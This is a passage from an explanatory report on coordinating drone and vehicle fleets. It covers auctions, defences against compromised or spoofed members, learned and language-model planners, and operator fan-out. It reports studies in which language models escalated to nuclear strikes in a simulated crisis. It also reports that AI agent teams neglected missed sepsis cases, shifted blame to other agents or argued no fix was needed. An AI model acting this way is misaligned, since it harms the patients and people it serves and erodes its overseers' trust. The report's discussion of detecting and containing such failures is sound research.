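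It also supports a conclusion experts reached in a wargame run by two US research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that they played out a South China Sea crisis, set six years ahead, in which the United States and China both used large uncrewed fleets. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such vehicles even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, found that existing rules don't suit these vehicles well. Some require precautions such as a permanent lookout, which an uncrewed vessel can't keep, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

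Published rules can partly replace the missing reports, because they help the other side understand what a given move means. An opponent who knows the rules could exploit them, for example by moving boats as close as possible without provoking a reaction, but Shugart argues that the United States would give little away by publishing them, since it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning.

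### Whether automation speeds up or restrains a crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the research institute RAND, gives the most direct evidence of a danger from speed. In its wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is risky because people have less chance to notice that the other side is backing down when a group of vehicles has more autonomy. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. The report is exploratory, and a single game can show that unintended escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

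Other games suggest that uncrewed vehicles can calm a crisis. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told each that an opponent had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Three teams were told that the aircraft's crew of four had died, and all three planned airstrikes. The other four were told that the aircraft was a drone, and none of them attacked. They mostly chose diplomatic protests and limited precautions such as armed escorts.

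The formula for when to react explains why. A missed threat does less harm when no crew is aboard, so a group can wait for stronger evidence before it does anything drastic. An uncrewed boat can wait for a second look when a captain responsible for 20 sailors might not. But Lin-Greenberg warns that the lower risk may lead states to send drones into contested areas more often. There could then be more incidents, even if fewer of them escalate. Each team in the study responded to only one scripted event, so the games did not test a series of quick reactions.

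The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, ran two tabletop exercises in 2023 with 29 national security professionals. Some players knew how far a rival state had adopted AI, while others did not. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the groups' initial responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. Most players combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. With so few players, the exercises could easily have missed a moderate effect of knowing about the rival's AI. The rival's moves followed a script and people made the decisions on the players' side, so the result is only weak evidence of how two automated groups would react to each other.

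CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past events would treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare. Similarly, a system using a base rate of one hostile contact in 1,000 will give little weight to a single alarm that might frighten a tired officer. But this restraint depends on the system's starting probability being right. If an engineer sets it at 5%, as in the guarding study, or the software raises it each time the other side reacts, the same calculation will lead the system to recommend action.

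The goal people give a system matters too. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that all five language models tested in a simulated crisis showed forms of escalation. League and Dawson had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause, since their games also differed from earlier ones by letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

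The simulated boats had a similarly narrow goal, since they were not penalized for false alarms. A group working near another country's vehicles would need a score that penalizes provocation, or a rule that makes it hold back until a person has looked at the evidence.

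## When a member of the group is deceived or compromised

An opponent can disrupt a group of vehicles by taking control of just one member, or by misleading it about its own position, because the others act on what it reports. A member that sends false information or departs from the plan, whether through a fault or an attack, is called a compromised vehicle.

In the three-drone auction, one false bid does more harm than losing the drone that made it. With honest bids, A won site 1 with a 9, C won site 2 and B took site 3, for a total of 17. Suppose B is compromised and bids 10 for site 1, where its true score is 8, then never flies there. A loses site 1 and wins site 2 with a bid of 8, which pushes C to site 3 for 5 points. The honest drones score 13, and nobody visits site 1. If B had crashed before the auction, A and C would have scored 15 and missed only site 3.

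Nothing in the messages looks wrong. If B had flown to site 1, the group would have scored 21, the best possible total. The exaggerated bid does harm only because B leaves the work undone, and the auction has no step that checks whether the winning bidder does the work.

The remedies for lost vehicles don't help either, because B still sends heartbeats and can renew its claim as often as the rules require. In Lott and Honary's version of the auction, a release message cannot erase a stronger competing claim. That rule stops an outdated message from cancelling a good bid, but it also protects B's false 10. In the bundle version, B could hold as many sites as the cap on its list allows.

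### Crashes, wrong positions, false reports and detours

| Problem | What the others receive | What goes wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing | Tasks wait until the drone's claims expire | Missed heartbeats |
| Wrong position | Regular messages with the wrong location | The drone wins tasks it is badly placed to do | Neighbours that measure where it is |
| False report | A sighting or a bid that isn't true | The others fly to the wrong place, or leave a site to a drone that never goes | A second look, or a missed deadline |
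| Detour | Positions that match the plan | The drone enters an area it should avoid | A neighbour that expected to see it elsewhere |

If someone fakes the satellite signals a drone navigates by, the drone can report a wrong position even though no one has taken control of it and its software is working as designed.

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, simulated a dispatch service in which some vehicles reported false positions. Honest vehicles collected passengers in central San Francisco, with demand modelled on real taxi records. Compromised vehicles reported positions that won them requests, then left the passengers waiting until the requests lapsed. In these simulations, the queue of requests could stay bounded while cancellations kept rising.

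A queue can level off because requests expire, not because anyone answers them. If one call for help arrives each minute and lapses after 30 minutes, the queue never grows much beyond 30, even if nobody answers any. An operator who watches only the queue would think the calls were being handled, so Francos and colleagues recommend also keeping a running count of missed deadlines.

If the dispatcher could reassign vehicles until pickup, false position reports could repeatedly divert honest vehicles from one passenger to another. Fixed assignments prevented this, but a compromised vehicle then blocked every request it won until that request lapsed.

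The evidence on false sightings is weaker. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four vehicles guarding an area, one of which misreported where an intruder was. A central commander run by a language model accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs. Intruders got through more often than when reports were honest, by 12 percentage points against the commander's team and 5 points against a team that used an auction, but both increases could be chance given the number of runs.

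### Checking who sent a message

A digital signature lets a drone check that a message came from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Auctions need signatures because drones pass on one another's bids, and a compromised relay could otherwise alter a bid or invent one from a drone that doesn't exist. If every bidder signs its own bids, a relay can only pass them on or drop them.

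Signatures don't protect against B's false 10, because B signs it correctly. They also work only if each drone keeps its key secret. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) counts any robot whose key has leaked as compromised. It assumes that a trusted authority gave every robot its identity before the mission and that no robot joins later.

Without such identities, one attacker could pose as ten drones, and any defence that counts members would fail. In the flooded district, this assumption would be hard to maintain by noon, when another agency arrives with its own drones. Somebody would have to issue the new drones keys on the spot or keep the two groups apart.

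### Discarding the extreme values

Some defences work only if the number of robots sending false information stays within a limit, F, that the designer sets in advance. The best known is the weighted-mean subsequence reduced algorithm (W-MSR), for groups that reach agreement by averaging. At each step, a robot discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own.

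Suppose a drone measures the flood at 2.1 metres and receives 2.0, 2.2 and 9.0 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it drops the 9.0 and the 2.0 and averages the remaining value with its own to get 2.15. If the neighbour that reported 2.2 also reports 9.0, the drone drops only one of the two 9.0s, and its estimate becomes 5.55.

Each robot needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, so that at least one value is left after it discards 2F. W-MSR guarantees that the honest robots agree on a value within the range of their own starting values if the network is also robust enough. Roughly, a network is robust enough if, in any two separate groups of robots, enough members have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

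Drones can have many links and still fail to agree. Suppose every drone in two groups of ten hears the rest of its own group and one drone from the other group. If one group starts at 2 metres and the other at 3, then with F = 1 each drone discards the only value it hears from the other group, and the groups never agree. Checking a network for robustness takes a lot of computing, so *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses a simpler test based on how many neighbours each honest robot has.

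The method slows the spread of true information as well as false. If only one drone detects the rising water, its neighbours treat the new reading as an outlier, and the group's estimate does not change until at least F + 1 honest robots have measured the rise.

Auctions can't use this remedy, because a rule that discarded the highest bid would reject the best-placed drone every time. Averaging also relies on several drones measuring the same water, but only B knows its own score first-hand. The others could recalculate B's bid from its position, but B could report a false position to match.

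### Accusing and blocking

The others can still compare what a drone reports with what they see. In one of their tests, Wardega and colleagues had robots follow a moving target that only nearby robots could see, so the rest relied on reports. A robot accused the sender of a report in any of these cases:

- the accuser was close enough to the reported place to see the target, and saw nothing;
- the accuser saw the target somewhere it could not have reached in the time;
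- the report had arrived faster than the network could carry it;
- two reports from the same sender would require the target to exceed its top speed.

When one robot accuses another, a third can't tell which is lying. But if honest robots accuse only compromised ones, at least one of the two must be compromised. Each robot signs its accusations, and the others pass them on until all the robots have the same set. Each robot then finds the largest group of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores reports from both the accuser and the accused in each one.

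In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 are compromised. Robots 0 and 3 accuse robot 1, while robots 3 and 5 accuse robot 6. The procedure picks the pairs 0–1 and 3–6, so the group ignores reports from those four and trusts robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3, which are honest, still follow the target and pass on messages.

The blocklist works without an advance estimate of how many robots are compromised, and one honest observer is enough to spread true information. The network only has to stay connected after the loss of any F robots, where F is the number compromised. This is a weaker condition than the robustness W-MSR needs. With two compromised robots, W-MSR needs at least five neighbours per robot, while the blocklist needs at least three.

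Wardega and colleagues tested the blocklist in simulation on three jobs.

| Job | Honest robots | Compromised robots | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | Sightings of a target that wasn't there |
| Agreeing on the time | 100 | 45 | Clocks 1,000 steps ahead |
| Working out positions | 120 | 50 | Position references off by up to 20 metres in each direction |

In all three jobs, the honest robots eventually blocked every compromised one and their errors returned to normal levels. W-MSR did badly on the first two jobs and doesn't apply to the third. When it was set to tolerate all 100 compromised robots, it required each robot to have at least 201 neighbours, and news of the moving target couldn't spread. When it was set to tolerate only 15, some robots followed the target, but the false sightings never lost their influence.

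The blocklist acts only after the damage has begun. Clock errors kept jumping to 1,000 steps until about step 400, when the last compromised robot was on every list. The blocklist also excludes one honest robot for every compromised one. In the target test, the group eventually ignored the sightings of 200 of its 300 robots, 100 of them honest. A swarm of 300 can tolerate that loss more easily than eight drones over a flood.

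### Scores for trust

A gentler approach is to build up evidence about each vehicle before acting. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) return to the San Francisco fleet and give every vehicle two scores.

The position score measures how much a vehicle's reported location can be trusted. It was calibrated on about 227,000 satellite-navigation readings from real drones and ground vehicles, some taken while someone was faking the signals. The behaviour score rises when a vehicle completes a pickup. It falls when a request assigned to the vehicle lapses, or when the vehicle does not reach a passenger by the time it should have.

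The dispatcher uses the scores to label each vehicle cooperative, suspect or adversarial. A vehicle with one very bad score is labelled adversarial and permanently removed. A vehicle needs two good scores to be labelled cooperative. All other vehicles are labelled suspect and keep working while evidence builds up.

Without this monitoring, a single compromised vehicle destabilised a fleet of 35 honest ones, meaning that the total number of waiting and cancelled requests kept growing. Compromised vehicles that reported false positions close to their true ones were harder to detect by location but still did harm. The behaviour score caught these, though more slowly. Using both scores left the fewest compromised vehicles in service and gave the lowest cost. It removed few honest vehicles by mistake, while the behaviour score alone removed none.

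Detection was slow compared with the length of a drone flight. The position score averaged 67 readings, taken one a minute, so it could not flag any vehicle in the first hour. The behaviour score is the share of good marks in a vehicle's record, which starts with one good and one bad. Each penalty adds a quarter of a bad mark, so a vehicle that never completes a pickup needs 32 penalties to fall from 0.5 to the removal limit of 0.1. A lapsed request can bring two penalties, so the vehicle must abandon at least 16 passengers before it is removed. A drone fleet would need more frequent readings and heavier penalties, and would then misjudge honest drones more often.

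Planners that simulate the future lose more performance than simple ones when a vehicle sends false reports undetected, because they rely on that vehicle's work several steps ahead. After the dispatcher had removed the compromised vehicles, looking ahead helped again, but only with a long enough horizon and enough spare vehicles to clear the backlog. With 49 uncompromised vehicles, one compromised vehicle and a 30-minute horizon, the look-ahead planner had fewer waiting and cancelled requests than simple rematching.

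Both scores have limitations. The position score needs a second source for the vehicle's location, and the simulation used the true location. Francos and colleagues did not test vehicles that complete some tasks and abandon others, which could allow them to keep an acceptable behaviour score.

### Routes that leave no time for a detour

An attacker might use a compromised vehicle to gain access to a place, such as a helicopter landing site, rather than to disrupt the work. The vehicle can leave its route while still reporting the positions the planner expects. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) simulated this on a warehouse-like grid with a central planner and up to 100 robots. When the planner relied on the robots' own position reports, it missed nearly all the forbidden detours.

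They added two defences. Each robot also reported which others it saw, so a robot that was missing from its expected place or seen in the wrong one raised an alarm. The planner also announced only a few steps of the plan at a time, which made it hard for a compromised robot to know when no other robot would see it. With these defences and 100 robots, the planner missed 22% of forbidden detours by attackers willing to risk being noticed. The method guarantees that an attacker who moves only when certain of escaping notice will never attempt a forbidden detour, as long as the compromised robots can't coordinate.

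Security depended mostly on how often other robots saw each robot. Every scenario was secure against the cautious attacker if each robot was seen at least once every 10 steps. Bold attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time when the longest gap between sightings was under 15 steps, but about 70% of the time when it was 40.

Eight drones spread over a city district seldom pass one another by chance, so the planner has to schedule the meetings. *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning* (2024) builds them into the routes, and adds spare robots as extra observers when no secure plan exists without them. The timing rests on simple geometry. If a drone with top speed v leaves one meeting at point p and arrives at the next, at point q, after time T, it can have visited a point x on the way only if

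distance(p, x) + distance(x, q) < v × T.

The points a drone can visit between two meetings without being late form an ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the forbidden area, a drone that arrives on time can't have been there. Suppose two meetings are 600 metres and 50 seconds apart and the drone's top speed is 15 metres per second. At the midpoint of the direct line, it can stray up to 225 metres to either side, so a landing site 300 metres to the side is out of reach. With 60 seconds between meetings it could stray 335 metres, so arriving on time would no longer rule out a visit to the site.

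A rigid timetable leaves no room for new tasks, such as helping a stranded person nobody knew about. *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (Yang and Tron, 2025) addresses this with small sub-teams. One robot in each sub-team always stays on the planned route and keeps its meetings. The others may leave for a new task if they can rejoin by a deadline that keeps their ellipse clear of forbidden areas. The robots store these deadlines before the mission, and a safety filter makes a robot abandon its task if it would otherwise return late.

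The method was tested in one small simulation, with a sub-team of three robots and two other sub-teams of one robot each. The three-robot sub-team completed two of the four unplanned tasks. It dropped one because no robot was free, and never attempted the other because no robot could have returned in time. Robots in a sub-team divide tasks by exchanging numbers, which the method assumes they report honestly. A false number could still distort who does what, because the meetings only limit where a compromised robot can go without detection.

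### Excluding the wrong vehicle

An attacker can exploit any power to exclude members. In a group of eight, if two accusations were enough to remove a drone, two compromised drones could remove the other six. The blocklist limits this because each compromised drone can appear in only one pair, and so can silence at most one honest drone. Two compromised drones could therefore silence at most two of the six honest ones, but four could silence all four honest ones.

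This limit holds only if honest robots never accuse one another. Suppose a drone's satellite fix drifts by one building. It flies to what it takes to be the school roof, sees nobody, and accuses the drone that correctly reported a person there. The group may then ignore both, although neither is compromised. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work, but most accusations may be mistaken. If, in every 1,000 flights, one involves a compromised drone and 20 involve an honest fault that looks the same, a detector that flags all 21 drones will be wrong about 20 of them.

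Francos and colleagues acknowledge that congestion, broken hardware or lost messages can look like sabotage in their behaviour score. Removing one honest vehicle by mistake would leave the San Francisco fleet with too few. About 1.02 requests arrived each minute and each took up to 33.9 minutes of a vehicle's time on average, so the service needed at least 34.6 vehicles, and it had 35 honest ones.

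They suggest milder responses than permanent removal, including temporary quarantine, a lower priority for new tasks, checks by a second vehicle and reinstatement after fresh evidence. These suit the flooded district well, where a suspect drone can keep searching while another drone repeats its blocks and the group treats its sightings as leads to confirm. It can bid normally again once two neighbours have measured its position and found that it matches its reports. A compromised drone could also pass that check, so a suspect drone should need stronger evidence and the operator's approval before it drops parcels near people.

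## Planners that are trained or built on language models

Engineers write an auction's bidding rules and scoring formula by hand. A group of vehicles can instead learn its rules by trial and error in simulation. An operator can also describe the mission in ordinary words and have a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, turn the description into tasks.

### Learning by trial and error

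A policy is a function that takes the information a vehicle has and returns the vehicle's next action. In reinforcement learning, a computer runs a simulated mission many times and adjusts the policy towards the choices that led to good results. The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for autonomous boats that take measurements, carry goods and do maintenance work at sea. Some maintenance tasks need several boats with different abilities. New tasks keep appearing, and storms slow the boats and interrupt their radio. At the end of each simulated mission, the team gets a single reward, which is lower if the mission took longer, tasks were left unfinished or more boats went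 to a task than the task needed.

Because the reward comes only at the end, the training program can't tell directly which choices earned it. It runs the same mission several times and takes the average reward, b. For each choice in a run with reward R, it then changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | o).

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to task a when the boat had information o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of change in the weights that makes this choice more likely. Suppose three runs score −90, −100 and −110, so the average is −100. The program makes every choice in the −90 run more likely and every choice in the −110 run less likely. Poor choices in a good run also become more likely, but over thousands of missions poor choices turn up more often in poor runs. In this case the results levelled off within 5,000 training missions.

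The boats train together in a simulator, which runs the whole team and computes the shared reward. At sea, each boat would run its own copy of the policy, using its own observations and any messages it receives. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) describes drones that work this way. Their policy also worked with team sizes not used in training.

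When a boat with a trained policy becomes free, it does one calculation and sets off, without waiting for rounds of bidding. The policy can also learn to coordinate boats without explicit rules. Suppose one boat is waiting at a site that needs two, and a second boat could either join it or take a measurement nearby. CBBA needs extra rules for joint tasks, such as the limits on waiting that Whitten and colleagues added. A trained policy can learn when to join because, in training, leaving a partner waiting too long lengthens the mission and lowers the reward.

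### Boats in a storm

Lin and colleagues compared their policy with four conventional methods in 100 simulated missions for each team size. The table shows the average mission length in time steps when half the tasks were measurements, a quarter were maintenance and a quarter were transport.

| Method | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 32 boats, 200 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 75.9 | 109.5 | 87.3 |
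| Each boat takes its cheapest task | 85.8 | 129.4 | 93.6 |
| CBBA | 90.5 | 139.7 | 105.3 |
| Central greedy planner | 101.8 | 129.2 | 91.4 |
| Central Hungarian method | 109.0 | 153.8 | 99.5 |

The policy was fastest at every fleet size, although it had trained only with 12 to 30 boats and 75 to 150 tasks. It beat the best conventional method by 15% with 32 boats but by only 5% with 100. CBBA did worse than having each boat take the task that took it the least effort, which Lin and colleagues attribute to CBBA's several rounds of messages. The central planners did worst in the smallest team, where each boat that lost contact with the planner was a large share of the fleet.

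Part of the policy's lead probably comes from its training in storms, which the conventional methods ignored when estimating travel times. An auction whose scores allowed for a typical storm delay might have come closer to the policy's performance, but the comparison didn't include one. The same program generated the storms for training and testing, so the results don't show how the policy would handle other kinds of weather.

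### From a sentence to a plan

Suppose the operator of the vehicles over the flooded district types "Search the roofs near the school and stay away from the depot." A typical system divides the work as follows.

| Step | Result | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the sentence | A search task and an area to avoid | Language model |
| Find the places | Coordinates for twelve roofs | Language model that can read maps |
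| Check the request | No unknown commands or drones | Conventional software |
| Assign tasks and plan routes | A list of roofs and a route for each drone | Auction or route planner |
| Approve | The operator sees the roofs marked on the map | A person |

*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that use language models to dispatch drones, recommends a division of work in which the language model doesn't replace the optimisation and specialised software still has to make sure that the drones can physically carry out the plan.

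In an early version of the system in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the language model also wrote the code that planned the routes. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. In the final version, fixed software divides the points among the drones to keep the longest route short. It also discards answers with several evenly spaced points in a straight line, because this pattern suggests that the model made them up.

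Tests of the system covered 255 simulated missions with one to five drones and three different language models. The operator's sentence described a possible incident, such as a house fire or an oil spill, but not its location. The drones found the incident in 244 missions, or 96%. One drone took 505 seconds on average, compared with 2,432 seconds for photographing the whole map in strips. With five drones, the system took 363 seconds and photographing the map took 719.

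These missions counted as successes if at least one reported picture showed the incident. The median mission reported 37 pictures, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57% of the reported pictures showed the fire. In five of the eleven failures, the language model marked no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its onboard software didn't report it. Sautenkov and colleagues tuned the detection software on the maps they used for testing, so the success rate on new maps could be lower.

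Mistakes can enter before planning starts, when software interprets a spoken command. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns speech into one of 13 commands for a named drone or team. A small language model corrects errors such as "drone tree" for "drone three". In tests with computer-generated voices in 11 accents, the system got both the command and the drone right 70% of the time with clear sound and 63% with background noise. Without the corrections, the figures were 51% and 42%. Some test commands deliberately left out the drone's name, which made them harder to interpret.

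The system asks the operator to confirm a command if the language model reports low confidence, so a wrong command can still get through when the reported confidence is high. Critical commands such as "abort" always need confirmation, which prevents a misheard word from ending a mission but also delays a real emergency stop.

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* tested 90 instructions that added a task, reported an obstacle or changed a priority. The language model classified 83 correctly, and all seven errors involved vague wording. For example, it classified "There is a new situation near (7, 15) that needs attention" as an obstacle report when it was meant to add a task. Over the flooded district, this mistake would send drones around a person who needed help. The system therefore asks a question when an instruction is vague.

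Four small ground robots also used this system for 12 real tasks in a room, and they replanned when a person reported an obstacle or added a task. In simulation, teams of four finished 27% sooner on average than with CBBA. That gain came from the conventional planner, which measured distances around walls, so it isn't evidence that the language model improved performance.

*CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a stricter set of checks for simulated swarms. Software screens each command for safety and gives the language model a list of permitted actions. A fixed program then rejects any plan that is badly formed or uses an action not on the list.

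### One model for all the drones, or one for each

A language model can also fly the drones. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, compared two ways of flying four simulated drones. In one, a single model chose every drone's next move. In the other, the model acted as a commander and wrote instructions for four agents, each flying one drone. Each model flew 30 missions under each arrangement. In the hardest missions, the drones had to read numbers on three signs, add them up, and fly to the end of the corridor marked with the sum. Two real drones also attempted this task, six times with each of three commanders.

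| Model | One model flies all four drones | Commander with one agent per drone | Real flights with two drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 93% | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 87% | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 43% | 1 of 6 |

For the larger models, the main advantage of a commander was speed. When a single large model chose every move, the group made about eight moves a minute, compared with 29 with separate agents. Smaller models often gave the four drones identical instructions. Of the nine real flights that failed, five ended before the drones had read all three numbers, and three failed because of a misread number or an addition error.

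These success rates overstate the weaker models' ability. A mission counted as a success as soon as any drone announced its arrival while close to the target, and the weaker commanders often succeeded by chance, without the correct sum. Park and colleagues also did not compare the models with a conventional allocator. A fixed rule could have given each drone its own corridor, leaving the language model only to read the signs and add the numbers.

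### What the group gives up

CBBA is proven to give no two drones the same task, provided that messages get through and the bidding settles. A trained policy has no such proof. A reward that penalises sending too many boats makes duplicate assignments less common but can't rule them out. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* notes that learning-based methods sometimes succeed less often than auctions for this reason.

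How much this matters depends on the mission, because auctions also lose much of the protection their proof gives when the radio link is bad. Rossano and colleagues point out that they can also lose it when robots discover only during the mission that their tasks depend on one another. The proof is therefore most useful for independent tasks over a good network, where a trained policy helps least.

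Unfamiliar conditions are a bigger risk. Lin and colleagues' policy gives every available task a probability, and the boat goes to the most probable one. The probabilities always add up to one, even in a situation unlike any in training, so a high probability doesn't show that the policy can handle it. Training can also weaken a model at jobs it wasn't trained for. When Park and colleagues trained a small model to fly one drone, its success rate at that job rose from 0% to 31%, but its success rate as a commander fell from 33% to 3%.

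Language models add another source of unpredictability. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that the same sentence can produce different plans each time. The group may therefore get a different plan during the mission from the one that worked in rehearsal.

It is also harder to find out why a drone made a particular choice. In the three-drone auction, the record shows that A got site 1 because its bid of 9 beat B's 8. With a neural network, the record shows the inputs and the chosen task, but the weights in between don't provide a reason that an operator can check. A language model can write an explanation, but this is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its choice. The text can still be useful. Park and colleagues could separate reasoning from luck because the commanders' written instructions showed whether the commanders had found the right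 sum.

### Checking the plan with an ordinary allocator

A group can recover some of the lost protection by running a conventional auction alongside the trained policy. Software first checks that the policy's plan does not assign two drones to the same roof, that every drone has enough battery and that no route enters a forbidden area. If the plan passes, the software uses whichever of the two plans has the higher total score.

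In the three-drone example, the auction's plan scores 17. If the policy proposes the assignment worth 21, the group uses that instead. If the policy sends both A and B to site 1, the check rejects that plan and the group uses the auction's. The chosen plan never scores less than the auction's, so whenever the auction is guaranteed at least half the best total, the chosen plan is too.

This comparison is only as reliable as the scores it uses. In Lin and colleagues' test, the conventional scores left out the storms, so a comparison based on them could have rejected the faster plan. Software can check conflicts, batteries and forbidden areas directly, so it makes sense to be strict about those and to reject a plan on its score only if it scores much worse.

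The comparison also requires every drone's choices and scores in one place, which brings back some of the messages that the policy avoided. The operator's laptop can make the comparison before take-off, but after that a drone behind a tower block can check only its own part of the plan. The drones must also agree on which plan to follow, because if some follow one and some follow the other, a roof can be left without a drone.

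An allocator doesn't check whether its mission is the right one. If the software transcribes "school" as "pool", the allocator will still divide the roofs around the swimming pool among the drones without conflict. A safety filter, which blocks actions that break fixed limits, wouldn't detect the error either. The operator has to catch it, ideally by seeing the chosen places on a map before the drones leave.

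### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Giving every drone its own agent worked well for Park and colleagues, but it can leave nobody responsible for the whole result. The best evidence of this problem comes from software agents, not vehicles. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent but were less aligned with the values their developers had trained into them.

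In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The data provided made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another.

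With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. Good results on one task didn't predict good results on the other, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, on a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation.

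Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice the missed cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some wrote that another agent should deal with it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, which could be chance.

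The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with a safety lead and a written specification | 32 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's work. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. On the recommender, a lead and a specification together closed about two-thirds of the gap, while a lead alone made little difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

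The study didn't test flying vehicles or lost radio contact, so it can only suggest what to look for in a group of drones. An agent that has finished searching its own blocks might see on the shared map that nobody has searched the bridge, but skip it because the bridge isn't its task. The matching remedy would be to make one agent responsible for the whole map and let it change any assignment. If lost radio contact splits the group, each part would need its own lead.

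## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Whether one operator can supervise eight drones, or a hundred, across the whole flooded district depends on how often the drones need attention and how long each request takes to handle. Roboticists use these two quantities to estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise at a required level of performance.

Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the formula

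fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

The neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance falls below the required level. The interaction time, IT, is how long the person takes to deal with the vehicle.

Suppose 100 drones each need a decision every 20 minutes, and each decision takes 15 seconds. That averages five decisions a minute, or 75 seconds of work, which is more than one person can handle. Each drone works alone for 1,185 seconds between decisions, so the fan-out is (1,185 + 15) / 15 = 80.

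Even 80 is too many in practice, because the operator would never have a spare second and requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the operator is busy for a share b of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

15 seconds × b / (2 × (1 − b)).

With 40 drones, the operator is busy half the time and a drone waits 7.5 seconds on average for attention. The average wait rises to 30 seconds with 64 drones and to well over two minutes with 76. Waits are longer when requests arrive together. If a gust pushes 20 drones off course at once, the last one waits 285 seconds for its turn.

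The formula also assumes that switching between drones takes no time. If the operator needs another five seconds to find each drone on the map and recall what it was doing, the fan-out drops from 80 to 60.

Early measurements gave much lower numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated search robots. The benefit of adding more robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite later work that put the limit at eight to twelve. By the formula, the limit is eight when each robot needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes.

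In the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, only one person per team could communicate with the robots during a run. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that one team sent in only four robots so that its supervisor could follow all the data. That person still spent most of the time on problems the robots couldn't solve. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors caused a significant share of the winning team's mistakes in the first two events. Its supervisor had been working at several computers, and the team moved everything to one before the final.

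### Ordering, approving and vetoing

An operator can supervise more vehicles if each one needs attention less often, if each decision takes less time, or if one decision covers several vehicles. *GURU* (2026) describes the aim as moving the operator from continuous piloting to setting the mission's intent and limits, handling exceptions and authorising actions.

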